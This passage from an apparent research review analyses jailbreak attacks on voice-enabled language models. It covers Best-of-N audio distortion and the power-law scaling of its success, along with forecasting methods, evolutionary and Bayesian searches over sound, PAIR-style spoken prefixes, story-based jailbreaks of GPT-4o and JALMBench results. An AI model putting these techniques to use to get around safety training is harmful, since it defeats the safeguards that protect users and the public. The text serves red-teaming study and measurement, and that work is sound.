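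The weakest premise is that every request has some chance of getting through, which would mean that any request eventually succeeds with enough attempts. Hughes and colleagues say their results point that way but need confirmation at much larger budgets. The number of attempts needed to break a request was spread fairly evenly across orders of magnitude, with no gap between easy and hard requests, which supports the premise. But between 29% and 41% of the spoken requests still failed after 7,200 attempts on the closed models. This shows only that such a request probably has a chance below about 0.04% per attempt. The chance could be 0.03%, in which case a few thousand more attempts would probably break the request, or so small that no attacker would ever succeed.

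## How success grows with the number of queries

The success rate of Best-of-N rises smoothly with the number of queries. Hughes and colleagues fitted a formula to this rise so that they could predict the results of a large attack from a smaller one. The formula describes a whole test set, while a single request follows a simpler rule.

### One request

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

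P(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. An attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of success and about 3/p for a 95% chance.

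Best-of-N draws a new distortion for every attempt, so p is the average chance of success over all the distortions the program might draw. The formula holds whether most distortions have a similar chance or a few account for nearly all the successes. It would not hold if the attacker drew one distortion and sent that clip N times, because some clips almost never work and resending one of those adds little.

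The formula also holds only if the attempts differ, a condition that *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) spells out for repeated attacks on text models. The input, the model or its defence must vary at random. The paper recommends checking this by counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. In its main experiments, this score was typically between 0.97 and 1.00. If an attacker sent one clip 500 times and got the same answer every time, the score would be 0.002, and the attacker would effectively have made one attempt.

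Counting a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds is a generous standard, and it suits an attacker who needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, which happens with probability p^k. Hughes and colleagues found that successful clips on Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on an average of 15% of replays. A clip with that success rate would work at least once in ten replays about 80% of the time, and on all ten about six times in a billion.

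### Five requests of unequal difficulty

A test set's success rate at a given number of queries is the average of its requests' individual success curves at that point. For example, a test set might contain five requests with per-attempt success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, the last of which never succeeds.

| Per-attempt probability | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
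|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the five | 15.2% | 34.8% | 54.5% | 72.6% |
| Power law fitted to the average | 14.9% | 34.7% | 55.6% | 72.2% |

The success rate for each request rises from near zero to near 100% as N grows about a hundredfold. The average over the five requests rises much more slowly, by 18 to 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in N, because only one or two requests are in the middle of their rise at any given N.

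The last row of the table comes from the formula

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

with a = 3.43 and b = 0.255, using natural logarithms. This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left-hand side by the same number, in this case about 0.56. In the example the left-hand side is 1.89, 1.06, 0.61 and 0.32 at the four budgets, so the actual multipliers are 0.56, 0.57 and 0.53. The fit is within about one point throughout, although none of the five requests follows a power law. For the request with p = 0.01 alone, the left-hand side falls by a factor of about 10,000 between N = 100 and N = 1,000.

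An attacker who is interested in one request, and doesn't know which of the five kinds it is, also faces diminishing returns. The first attempt succeeds about 1 time in 45. If the first 100 attempts fail, the next one succeeds about 1 time in 700, and after 1,000 failures about 1 time in 5,000. The chance falls because the failures are evidence that the request was one of the hard ones from the start.

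### The law fitted to Best-of-N

Hughes and colleagues fitted the same formula to their measured success rates by drawing a straight line through a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N. They spaced the values of N evenly on the log scale, so that the thousands of points at large budgets would not dominate the fit, and left out the first five. The line fitted well for many text, image and audio models. The slope b was similar across many of them, but a, which sets the starting level, varied a lot.

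On GPT‑4o, success grew slightly faster at large N than a power law predicts. On Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, success levelled off, which the researchers attributed to the undercount from their own hand-checking.

The measured curve depends on how the researchers reshuffled their records. If a request first broke on attempt n, its record contains n − 1 failures and one success. A random shuffle is equally likely to put the success in any of the n positions, so the request counts as broken within N attempts with probability N/n. For example, a request that first broke on attempt 5,000 has a 20% chance of counting as broken within 1,000 attempts.

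By this arithmetic, the reshuffled curve should be too high at small budgets. A request with p = 0.001 has a 9.5% chance of breaking within 100 attempts. If its first success comes on attempt 200, the shuffled estimate is 50%, and if it comes on attempt 2,000, the estimate is 5%. Chance early successes raise the average estimate to about 28%. The full-budget rates are unaffected, but success rates at budgets of 50 or 100 from the same procedure are probably too high.

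### Why many exponentials average to a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains where the power law comes from. In it, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, six of whom had also worked on Best-of-N, re-analysed the Best-of-N records alongside data on language models solving mathematics problems, where the chance of at least one correct answer shows the same pattern. For each individual request or problem, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected from the single-request formula, and the power law appeared only when results were averaged across requests or problems.

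How quickly average success grows with the number of queries N depends on how many very hard requests the test set contains. Let p be the chance that a single query succeeds on a given request. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, at large N, the average share of requests still unbroken falls as a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. With b = 0.25, each time the threshold for "very hard" drops by a factor of ten, about 56% of the very hard requests remain below it. After N queries per request, an attacker has broken most requests with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it, so the unbroken share shrinks at the same slow rate as the share of requests with p below 1/N.

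Other densities produce other curves. If the requests are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of p down to some minimum, −log(success rate) eventually falls exponentially. The five-request example is a coarse version of this spread, apart from the request with p = 0. Its curve resembles a power law over the four budgets in the table but would stop resembling one soon afterwards. The example is plausible because the number of attempts that Hughes and colleagues needed per request was also spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

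Llama 3 8B was the exception in the Best-of-N data. Success rose faster than any power law on this model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had broken every request within the budget, so no highly resistant requests were left to slow the average.

Their explanation raises the question of why test sets should have the right mix of difficulties, and they offer two conjectures. One is that people who design benchmarks aim for a spread from easy to hard. The other is that researchers are more likely to notice and write up data that form a clean line. If either is right, the exponent depends on the choice of 159 questions as well as on the model, and a test set of only weapons questions might give quite a different curve.

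### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts per request and predicting the final success rate, at 7,200 attempts for speech and images and 10,000 for text. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points for speech, 6.3 for images and 4.4 for text. For comparison, success on the six commercial text models rose by 8 to 22 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so the law predicted most of the growth. The speech forecasts were the most accurate, but they cover only four models and a sevenfold increase in attempts.

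Forecasts were accurate for models that ended with low success rates and too low for those that ended with high ones. Hughes and colleagues attribute this partly to how unbroken requests are counted. In a run that stops at 1,000 attempts, a request that would have broken on attempt 5,000 is treated as unbreakable and contributes zero at every budget. Reshuffling raises the curve at small budgets, which would also make the fitted line too flat and the forecast too low, though the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

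An attempted correction gave every unbroken request a small probability instead of zero, drawn at random on a logarithmic scale between the lowest probability seen among broken requests and a value about 32 times lower. The factor of 32 came from a separate run on GPT‑4o‑mini. For text, the forecast error fell from 5.0 points to 3.3 on GPT‑4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for images, the corrected forecast overshot by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two models that had resisted best.

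The overshoot comes from the correction's assumption about requests that haven't broken yet. If the hardest broken request took about 1,000 attempts, the correction implies that roughly two-thirds of the requests still unbroken at that point will break by attempt 7,200. That is a reasonable guess for a weak model like GPT‑4o‑mini but a bad one for a model that firmly refuses most requests. A run of N failures gives an upper bound on the per-attempt success rate p (about 3/N, with 95% confidence) but no lower bound above zero, so any method that supplies one relies on a guess.

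### Forecasts from fewer queries

The most direct attempt to improve on this is a method called SABER, from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. It assumes that the values of p across a test set follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. From the number of successes on each request in a small trial, SABER estimates the distribution as a whole. It never has to decide what p is for an individual request that failed every time. If S(n) is the success rate observed at a small budget n, the forecast for a larger budget N is

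S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

so the unbroken share falls as a power of N, and α sets the speed.

The test used text versions of the 159 HarmBench requests, three kinds of attack, two models (GPT‑4.1‑mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using the share of the 100 attempts that succeeded as p in the single-request formula gave an error of 12.04 points, largely because this method predicts zero for every request without a success. SABER did worse on random changes to the letters of a request, the attack closest to Best-of-N on speech. For that attack on GPT‑4.1‑mini, it predicted 89.4% with one judge and 82.5% with the other, while the actual rates were 92.6% and 88.6%.

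The same experiments show why the success rate at one attempt is a poor guide to success over many. Against GPT‑4.1‑mini, random changes to letters were less effective on the first try than a trained attack model called ADV‑LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A comparison at N = 1 would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order for an attacker who can automate repeated attempts.

Developers use forecasting differently, because they care about rare failures across all users, who send different prompts. If prompt i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the single-request formula when all the pᵢ are equal. Often, most of this risk comes from a few unusually effective prompts that a small test will probably miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*,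 Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how effective the best prompt will be in a much larger sample. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models underneath. They used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the maximum for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is a wide margin, but only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error here, compared with 72% for a simpler method that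 assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

Hughes and colleagues predict what share of a fixed list of requests will succeed, while Jones and colleagues predict how well the single best prompt will work. Most of Jones and colleagues' experiments use the model's token probabilities, so a company can run the method on its own voice model but a query-only attacker can't. These papers don't test SABER or the extreme-value method on speech.

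### A drifting exponent

All of the forecasts based on a power law assume that b stays put as N grows. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that it doesn't. His model borrows from the physics of particles escaping from a trap. Each request has a baseline resistance α, and each random change to the input puts up an additional barrier η, whose height varies from one change to the next. An attempt then succeeds with probability

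p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

where T is the sampling temperature. (This α has nothing to do with SABER's.) When he averages over the barriers, the logarithm of p follows roughly a bell curve across requests. A bell curve has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, so the exponent should creep upwards as the budget grows.

Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests and, on two of the models, up to 10,000 random variations per request. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, and showed no sign of levelling off. His statistical model, fitted to the first 100 variations, predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution that SABER uses was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other.

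Some of the drift comes from a difference in definitions. Biroli measures the exponent of the unbroken share, whereas Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(success rate), and the unbroken share and −log(success rate) are nearly equal only once most requests have broken. In the five-request example, the exponent of the unbroken share rises from 0.11 to 0.16 to 0.22 across the table, while the exponent of −log(success rate) stays near 0.25. But under the Hughes law the exponent of the unbroken share could never exceed b, so a value above 2 contradicts that law for the models Biroli tested.

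It is unclear whether it is one for voice models. Like Dubey and colleagues, he mostly added noise inside the model, which a query-only attacker cannot do, though he found the same structure with random changes to letters. He also tuned the noise so that attempts succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time. On models that easy to break, nearly every request succeeds within a few hundred attempts, and the curve soon enters a range that no published experiment on GPT‑4o or Gemini speech has reached.

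Biroli also shows that because any test set is a finite list of requests, growth switches from a power law to an exponential at large budgets. Earlier work had reported this switch, which could be mistaken for a change in how the model fails. If the request with p = 0 is dropped from the example, only the request with p = 0.0001 is left unbroken beyond 10,000 attempts, so the unbroken share from there on is that request's exponential divided by four. When Biroli drew random subsets of his requests, the switch came later for larger subsets, as expected if the hardest request in the list sets the timing. This may also be why Llama 3 8B departed from the power law in the Best-of-N data.

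### Does every request break eventually?

Under the fitted law, −log(success rate) shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the success rate approaches 100%. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request.

In the five-request example, the true limit is 80%, because one request can never succeed. The law fitted to the first 10,000 attempts is accurate to within about a percentage point over that range, but it predicts 83% at 100,000 attempts and 90% at a million, and keeps rising. A good fit up to 7,200 attempts is therefore compatible with every remaining request eventually succeeding, and also with many of them never succeeding. The law predicts 100% because its formula assumes that no request has p = 0. The Beta distribution and Biroli's bell curve make the same assumption, so their accurate forecasts aren't evidence that every request will eventually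 succeed either.

Even if the law held exactly, reaching 99% success with the example's values of a and b would take about 8 billion attempts per request.

Judging errors also distort the measurements and can make attacks appear to succeed when they haven't. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to some request, but the automatic judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000. Over 7,200 attempts, there is a 99.9% chance that the judge would count the request as broken. Biroli had people check a sample of 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers flagged by his main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The overall pattern held under the stricter judge, but up to 43 of the 400 requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

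Llama 3 8B looks like the best example of a model on which every request eventually succeeds, but it has this problem too. Schaeffer and colleagues treat all 159 requests as broken, while Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94% on text for their Llama 8B model. The difference presumably comes from answers that human reviewers rejected, which would leave about ten requests that either needed more attempts or would never break.

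## Gradient-free search that learns from earlier answers

A Best-of-N attacker discards every answer except the one that ends the attack. In gradient-free search, the attacker scores each answer and uses the scores to decide what to send next. If xᵢ is the i-th clip and sᵢ its score, Best-of-N draws every clip from one fixed distribution, while a search draws the next clip from a distribution q that depends on everything so far:

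xₜ₊₁ ~ q(x | x₁, s₁, …, xₜ, sₜ)

If the search works, q concentrates on promising clips and the per-attempt probability p rises during the attack. This requires that the scores separate near misses from hopeless failures and that clips similar to a good clip tend to be good too.

### Greedy, evolutionary, Bayesian and estimated-gradient search

In greedy search, the attacker tries several changes to a clip, keeps the one that scores best and tries further changes on top of it. The method is easy to run but can get stuck, because the attacker never accepts a worse clip on the way to a better one.

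An evolutionary search works on a population of clips. In each generation, a program scores them all, drops the weakest, combines pairs of survivors and adds random changes (mutations). A variant called CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the clips' settings instead of a fixed set of parents. After each generation, it shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that scored best.

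Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each attempt takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the input with the most promising prediction. One version sorts past inputs into a good group and a bad group, estimates how densely each group covers the range of possible inputs, and picks an input where the good group is dense and the bad group is sparse.

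The remaining family estimates the gradient that the attacker can't see. The program changes one number in the input by a small amount δ, sends the result and records how far the score moved:

gᵢ ≈ [s(x + δeᵢ) − s(x)] / δ

Here eᵢ marks the number that changed. Each number needs its own query. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) point out in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* that a five-second clip contains 80,000 samples, so one full gradient would take 80,000 queries. They estimated the gradient at 100 random points instead.

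### Why a refusal makes a poor score

Scoring harmful answers 1 and everything else 0 gives an evolutionary search little to learn from. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, roughly 1.2% of attempts with random distortions succeeded. At that rate, all 20 clips in a generation would score 0 about four times out of five, leaving the program no basis for choosing parents. An attacker who wants only one answer already has it when a clip first scores 1, so a yes-or-no score can't guide the search for that answer.

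Sending each clip many times to estimate its chance of success would take more attempts than it saves. Telling a 2% chance from a 4% chance takes about 1,100 attempts at each setting, at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power. Estimating a gradient over the six distortion values in Best-of-N requires measurements at seven settings, or nearly 8,000 attempts for one step. That is more than the 7,200 attempts allowed in the main Best-of-N experiment, while an attacker who kept sending clips with a 2% chance would succeed after about 50 attempts on average.

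Researchers have therefore looked for scores with more than two values. A judge can grade an answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, or a program can measure how closely the answer resembles a stock refusal. The attacker can also apply one distortion to a batch of requests and count how many succeed, but this measures how well the distortion works in general and gives little information about any particular request.

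A finer scale helps only if the failures differ. Two short refusals will both get the lowest harm grade. One may resemble a stock refusal slightly more than the other, but at temperature 1 that difference may come from random sampling rather than the clip. A query-only attacker doesn't see the probability that the answer opens with a refusal, which would be a much better score because it could move from 99.9% to 99% while the model still refused every time.

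### Earlier attacks on speech recognition

Search worked better against speech recognisers, which do not refuse requests. Taori and colleagues tried to make a recogniser transcribe an ordinary recording as a two-word phrase of their choice by adding noise that a listener would barely notice. They began with an evolutionary search and switched to estimated gradients once a transcript was within two character edits of the target, because by then the clip needed only a few precise changes.

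After 3,000 generations, 35% of the 100 clips produced exactly the target phrase. The transcripts were on average 89% similar to their targets, so most of the failures were near misses. But the attack was on Mozilla's open-source version of a recogniser called DeepSpeech, and the attackers used the probabilities it gives to each character to score how close each attempt came. A customer of a commercial service would not normally get those probabilities.

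*SirenAttack* (2019) used a swarm of candidate clips, restarting each round from the best candidate of the previous one. It was less efficient and added more noise to the recordings than a version with access to gradients. The paper attributes both weaknesses to the missing gradient and loss information.

Commercial services were harder to attack, although some returned a confidence score with each transcript. An attack called Devil's Whisper used those scores and needed about 1,500 queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) reran it on five services, and it succeeded about half the time. Three of the five returned no confidence scores, so the team had to skip the steps that relied on them.

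The Occam attack used only the final transcript. It split the waveform, which can contain nearly 100,000 numbers, into smaller groups and ran CMA-ES on each group in turn. Occam succeeded every time against speech recognition from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, using about 30,000 queries, 20 times as many as Devil's Whisper.

The attacker in Occam has a graded score, although the service doesn't provide it. They need a clip that produces the chosen transcript while staying close to a harmless recording, and they can measure that closeness on their own computer. Attacks that see only final decisions usually start from a clip that already works, which here means a plain recording of the command. They then move it towards the harmless recording for as long as the transcript stays the same, so the attacker can measure progress after each query that preserves the transcript.

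A jailbreak search cannot start from a clip that already gets a harmful answer, because finding such a clip is the attacker's goal. Speech recognisers also tend to return the same transcript for the same clip, whereas a voice model at temperature 1 may refuse a clip that worked a minute earlier.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked voice assistants, including Siri and Google Assistant, with clips they made without sending any queries. The clips succeeded 52% of the time on average. This was a transfer attack, so it shows that weaknesses can carry over between speech systems, but it doesn't test whether search works on a closed one.

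### Searching for one distortion that breaks many requests

Hughes and colleagues tried greedy search on Gemini 1.5 before they discovered Best-of-N. They wanted a universal distortion, one that would jailbreak the model on many different requests, because an attacker could find it once and reuse it. This goal also let them give each distortion a graded score, the share of a batch of requests on which it worked.

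The search used 60 recordings, of which 20 were direct requests and 40 were requests that automated text attacks had already reworded. At each step, the program tried random distortions on the batch and either added the best one to those it had already chosen or added nothing. Trying 50 distortions per step, which took up to 3,000 attempts, worked well.

Success on the 60 recordings rose moderately and levelled off after about 12 steps. Success didn't improve on recordings the search had not used, and in most versions of the experiment it ended below the rate for undistorted clips.

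Chance can produce much of this pattern. If every distortion breaks 5% of requests, or three out of 60, the luckiest of 50 distortions will break about seven. The program will keep that distortion as though it had more than doubled the success rate, but it will break only about 5% of new requests. Hughes and colleagues attribute the failure to distortions rarely carrying over from one request to another, which would produce the same result.

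The team then tried CMA-ES, which drew distortions from a bell-shaped distribution, measured the share of a batch of requests that each one broke, and updated the distribution. They ran it on three sets of borderline requests, which broke 40% to 60% of the time when sent repeatedly. Borderline requests were a sensible choice because a yes-or-no answer carries the most information when both outcomes are about equally likely: one bit per attempt at 50%, compared with about 0.08 bits at 1%.

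Even so, the success rate fluctuated without a rising trend. The likely reason is that none of the distortions the program could produce was universal. Too few successes can't be the explanation, because about half the attempts succeeded.

Hughes and colleagues call the CMA-ES results preliminary and limit their conclusion to their own implementation, which they took from Wikipedia's article on the algorithm. They think further work is worthwhile, especially with access to token probabilities.

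Neither experiment tested whether search can break a single request in fewer attempts than Best-of-N, and the evidence on that question is indirect. Because small changes usually ruin a successful clip, Hughes and colleagues infer that step-by-step optimisation may struggle to beat random sampling on speech. Their inference is reasonable, but it rests on tests of one model, using clips that had already worked. A search needs scores that rise as clips get closer to one that works, and nobody has measured whether they do on a closed voice model.

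### Newer searches over sound

*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian optimisation and scored each answer by its resemblance to a refusal. The program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compared it with a set of standard refusals and used its similarity to the closest one as the score, with lower scores being better. The search adjusted only two settings, which of seven kinds of distortion to apply and how strongly to apply it. It began with ten trials spread across the range and then used the good-group and bad-group method described above.

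The researchers also limited how far the search could distort a clip. They set the limit using people's ratings of how intelligible sample recordings were, so that a model's odd answers would be less likely to result from unintelligible speech.

Their 1,495 prompts were text jailbreaks converted to speech, and many therefore worked before the search began. The table shows the two commercial models out of the five they retested with optimised clips. They counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. GPT‑4o separately judged whether each answer broke usage policies.

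| Model | No refusal phrase, original clips | No refusal phrase, optimised clips | Policy violations, original clips | Policy violations, optimised clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT‑4o audio | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

Optimised clips led to fewer refusals on both models, but not to more answers that broke the policies. On GPT‑4o, the share of violations fell by ten percentage points. One might expect this, because the search rewards answers for not sounding like refusals, so evasive or confused replies score well. Song and colleagues note that GPT‑4o often deflects politely without refusing. The answers to optimised clips were also less relevant to the prompts.

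The average harm grade did rise slightly on both models, which suggests the opposite. The before-and-after comparison may also be unreliable. The starting policy-violation figures match those for the full set of prompts, but the starting success rates don't, so the columns may cover different prompts.

The paper tested its clips on two closed models, GPT‑4o and Gemini, through their public interfaces. It doesn't report whether answers from those models guided the search or whether the clips were optimised on another model and then replayed. The optimised clips make up a single published dataset, which suggests replay, though the description of the search would fit either. The paper also didn't compare the clips with random distortions of the same strength and number, so even a clear gain would not show that the Bayesian step helped.

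*ERIS* (Zhang and Lin, 2025) has the strongest reported results for search over sound. Its evolutionary search mixes a spoken request with everyday background sounds from a library of 33. GPT‑4o grades each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the highest-scoring half of the clips become parents. Each new clip blends two parents that contain the same speech, so only the background changes. Some new clips also get a faint extra sound from the library. The search stops early if an answer gets a 5.

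Zhang and Lin tested 100 requests on four open models and counted grades of 4 or 5 as successes. The search succeeded on 95% of requests on average, compared with 51% for Best-of-N. The difference was largest on Qwen2‑Audio, at 91% against 24%, and smallest on the older Qwen‑Audio, at 100% against 75%.

The paper doesn't give the number of attempts for either method, so these figures don't show that the search needs fewer queries. Hughes and colleagues reached 87% with Best-of-N on DiVA, one of the same models, using up to 7,200 attempts per request, while Zhang and Lin report 48%. Zhang and Lin used a different test set and judge, but a much smaller number of attempts could also explain the gap.

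The search used GPT‑4o's grades to choose clips, and the final results also relied on them, with no report of people checking the answers. Any search that maximises a judge's grade will also favour answers that the judge grades too highly, and it has many chances to find them.

These experiments did not test any closed voice model, either by querying it directly or by transferring attacks to it. The open models may also have been easier to search. Random distortion alone succeeded on between a quarter and three-quarters of the requests, so the judge probably had plenty of partly harmful answers to rank. It would have far fewer from a commercial model that refuses almost every attempt.

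### Searching over spoken words

Search has clearly helped against a closed voice model when the attacker changed the words. Hughes and colleagues searched for spoken prefixes, passages of speech that make the model more likely to answer the request that follows. They adapted PAIR, an existing attack in which one language model rewrites a prompt until another complies. Feng and colleagues' survey of audio jailbreaks lists PAIR among several text attacks that researchers have since adapted to speech.

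In the adapted version, GPT‑4o writes a prefix, a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, and a program attaches the recording to four different requests. The voice model answers all four and a judge counts the successes. GPT‑4o then receives its earlier prefixes with their scores and writes a new one, for up to 30 rounds, or 120 attempts, per run. Repeated runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, in speech and in text, produced 164 prefixes that had each succeeded on at least three of their four requests.

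This search avoids the problems that stopped the searches over sound. A prefix can work on many requests, so its count out of four is often above zero, which gives GPT‑4o something to improve on. Each proposal also comes from a language model that has learned a lot about how people phrase persuasive requests, whereas a program that changes pitch and volume starts with no information about what might work.

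The team then combined the prefixes with Best-of-N, using one prefix for all requests to a given model and randomly distorting the prefix and request together.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Best-of-N alone, N = 6,000 | 59.1% | 70.4% |
| Success rate, Best-of-N with prefix, N = 6,000 | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Attempts per request with prefix to match Best-of-N alone | 31 | 24 |
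| Success rate of the best prefix without Best-of-N | 34.0% | 76.7% |

On Gemini Pro, the prefix cut the number of attempts per request needed to reach a 59% success rate from 6,000 to 31, a factor of 194. These numbers leave out the attempts used to find the prefix, but those are unlikely to matter much. Without a prefix, the roughly 65 requests that never succeeded would alone have used about 390,000 attempts. With one, all 159 requests together need fewer than 5,000. Even if the search took tens of thousands of attempts, the attacker would still use far fewer overall and could reuse the prefix on new requests.

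On Flash, the best prefix alone broke more requests than 6,000 attempts with distortions alone, yet the combined attack took 24 attempts to match the distortion-only result. Either the team used a different prefix in the combined attack, or distorting a good prefix makes it less effective.

Hughes and colleagues also replaced random distortions with random prefixes, drawing one of the 164 for each attempt. The success rate against Gemini Flash reached 50% after three attempts and 90% after 26. Against Gemini Pro, it reached 50% after 31 attempts and peaked at 74%, well above the 59% reached with up to 7,200 distortions. These rates may be somewhat inflated if the search for prefixes had also used some of the 159 requests. Still, varying the words evidently broke these two models much more efficiently than varying the sound.

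### Is a spoken prefix an attack on sound?

A prefix adds words rather than distorting the audio, so like any attack by wording, it could in principle work on a chained system. On that reasoning, the jump from 59% to 87% reflects persuasive wording rather than a weakness specific to voice input.

But most of the same prefixes did much worse as typed text. On Gemini Flash, the average prefix broke 34% of requests in speech and 5% in text, and 161 of the 164 broke more requests in speech. Of these, 44 broke more than 10% of requests in speech and none in text. On Gemini Pro, the averages were 6% in speech and 1% in text. Part of this gap could come from how the team collected the prefixes, since a search on speech keeps the ones that work in speech. However, Hughes and colleagues report that prefixes generally did better in speech whichever format the search used.

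The prefixes' effect therefore depended on both their wording and their delivery as speech. The most likely explanation is that Gemini's safety training covered manipulative wording more thoroughly in text than in speech. The researchers checked features such as length and content but found no clear pattern in which prefixes worked only when spoken.

Best-of-N's 59% and 71% success rates on plain requests measure how often changing the sound is enough when the words stay the same. The prefix attack's 87% and 94% rates measure what a query-only attacker can do with words and sound together, which is closer to what a real attacker would try. Fixing the gap between speech and text would probably weaken the prefixes considerably, but might not do much about random distortions.

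## Results on commercial voice models since 2024

In 2024, Best-of-N succeeded on 59% to 71% of requests to three closed voice models, with up to 7,200 attempts per request. Other researchers have tested closed voice models with one to 600 attempts per request, and most of their attacks changed the words instead of the sound. Their success rates range from 0% to 98%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they ran the tests.

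### Stories played to a phone

In May 2024, people could talk to GPT‑4o only through the ChatGPT app. For *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore played synthetic speech to the app from a laptop about 10 centimetres from the phone. They held roughly 1,000 conversations in ten days, and two of the researchers judged the answers by hand. Because this took so much manual work, they limited the test set to 30 questions, five from each of six categories that OpenAI's policies forbid.

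GPT‑4o refused most of the questions when Shen and colleagues asked them directly. Five written jailbreaks that had worked on the text versions of GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 did even worse when read aloud, succeeding in 5 of the 150 pairings of a jailbreak with a question (3.3%). The recordings lasted 171 seconds on average, and GPT‑4o sometimes replied during a pause between sentences, before it had heard the question. Most of the jailbreaks also drew a curt refusal when the attached question was harmless, such as a simple sum. The researchers suspect that a safeguard recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

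Short fictional stories did far better. The team wrote three, each taking about eight seconds to say, and delivered them over two turns of conversation. They succeeded 78% of the time on average, from 47% on questions about pornography to 93% on questions about fraud. The average counts each story separately, so it is close to the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker who tried all three stories on every question would have succeeded on at least 80% of the questions, because the first story alone succeeded on 73% and the other two must therefore have averaged 80%.

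It is unclear how much these results reveal about a speech-native model. Shen and colleagues describe GPT‑4o's voice mode as a single model, but their experiments can't distinguish it from the older pipeline that worked from a transcript. This is because the stories changed the words, which a transcript would also capture, and the plain questions succeeded equally often in all three synthetic voices.

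### JALMBench

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu et al., 2025) tested eight attacks on 12 audio models, using the same requests and the same judge. Two of the models are closed, GPT‑4o's audio model (gpt-4o-audio-preview-2024-12-17) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 246 requests came from four public test sets, and Google's text-to-speech software read them aloud. GPT‑4o graded each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. The rates below come from the revised paper and differ from those in the first version.

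| Attack, delivered in speech | Attempts per request | GPT‑4o audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 3% | 6% |
| One jailbreak template from a public collection | 1 | 6% | 72% |
| Story within a story (DeepInception) | 1 | 25% | 32% |
| Request split between speech and typed text | 1 | 35% | 94% |
| Examples of harmful answers placed first | 3 | 4% | 66% |
| Single audio edits, such as speed or noise | 18 | 6% | 9% |
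| Persuasive rewordings | 40 | 83% | 84% |
| Rewording guided by earlier answers (AdvWave) | up to 30 | 91% | 95% |
| Best-of-N | up to 600 | 65% | 98% |

The last row reports repeated sampling on newer models than the original Best-of-N experiment tested. At face value, GPT‑4o's audio preview was about as easy to break with 600 attempts as the Realtime API had been with 7,200, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was much easier to break than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Peng and colleagues set every model to always choose its most likely token. If that setting took effect on the commercial models, the attack succeeded through distortion alone, without random sampling.

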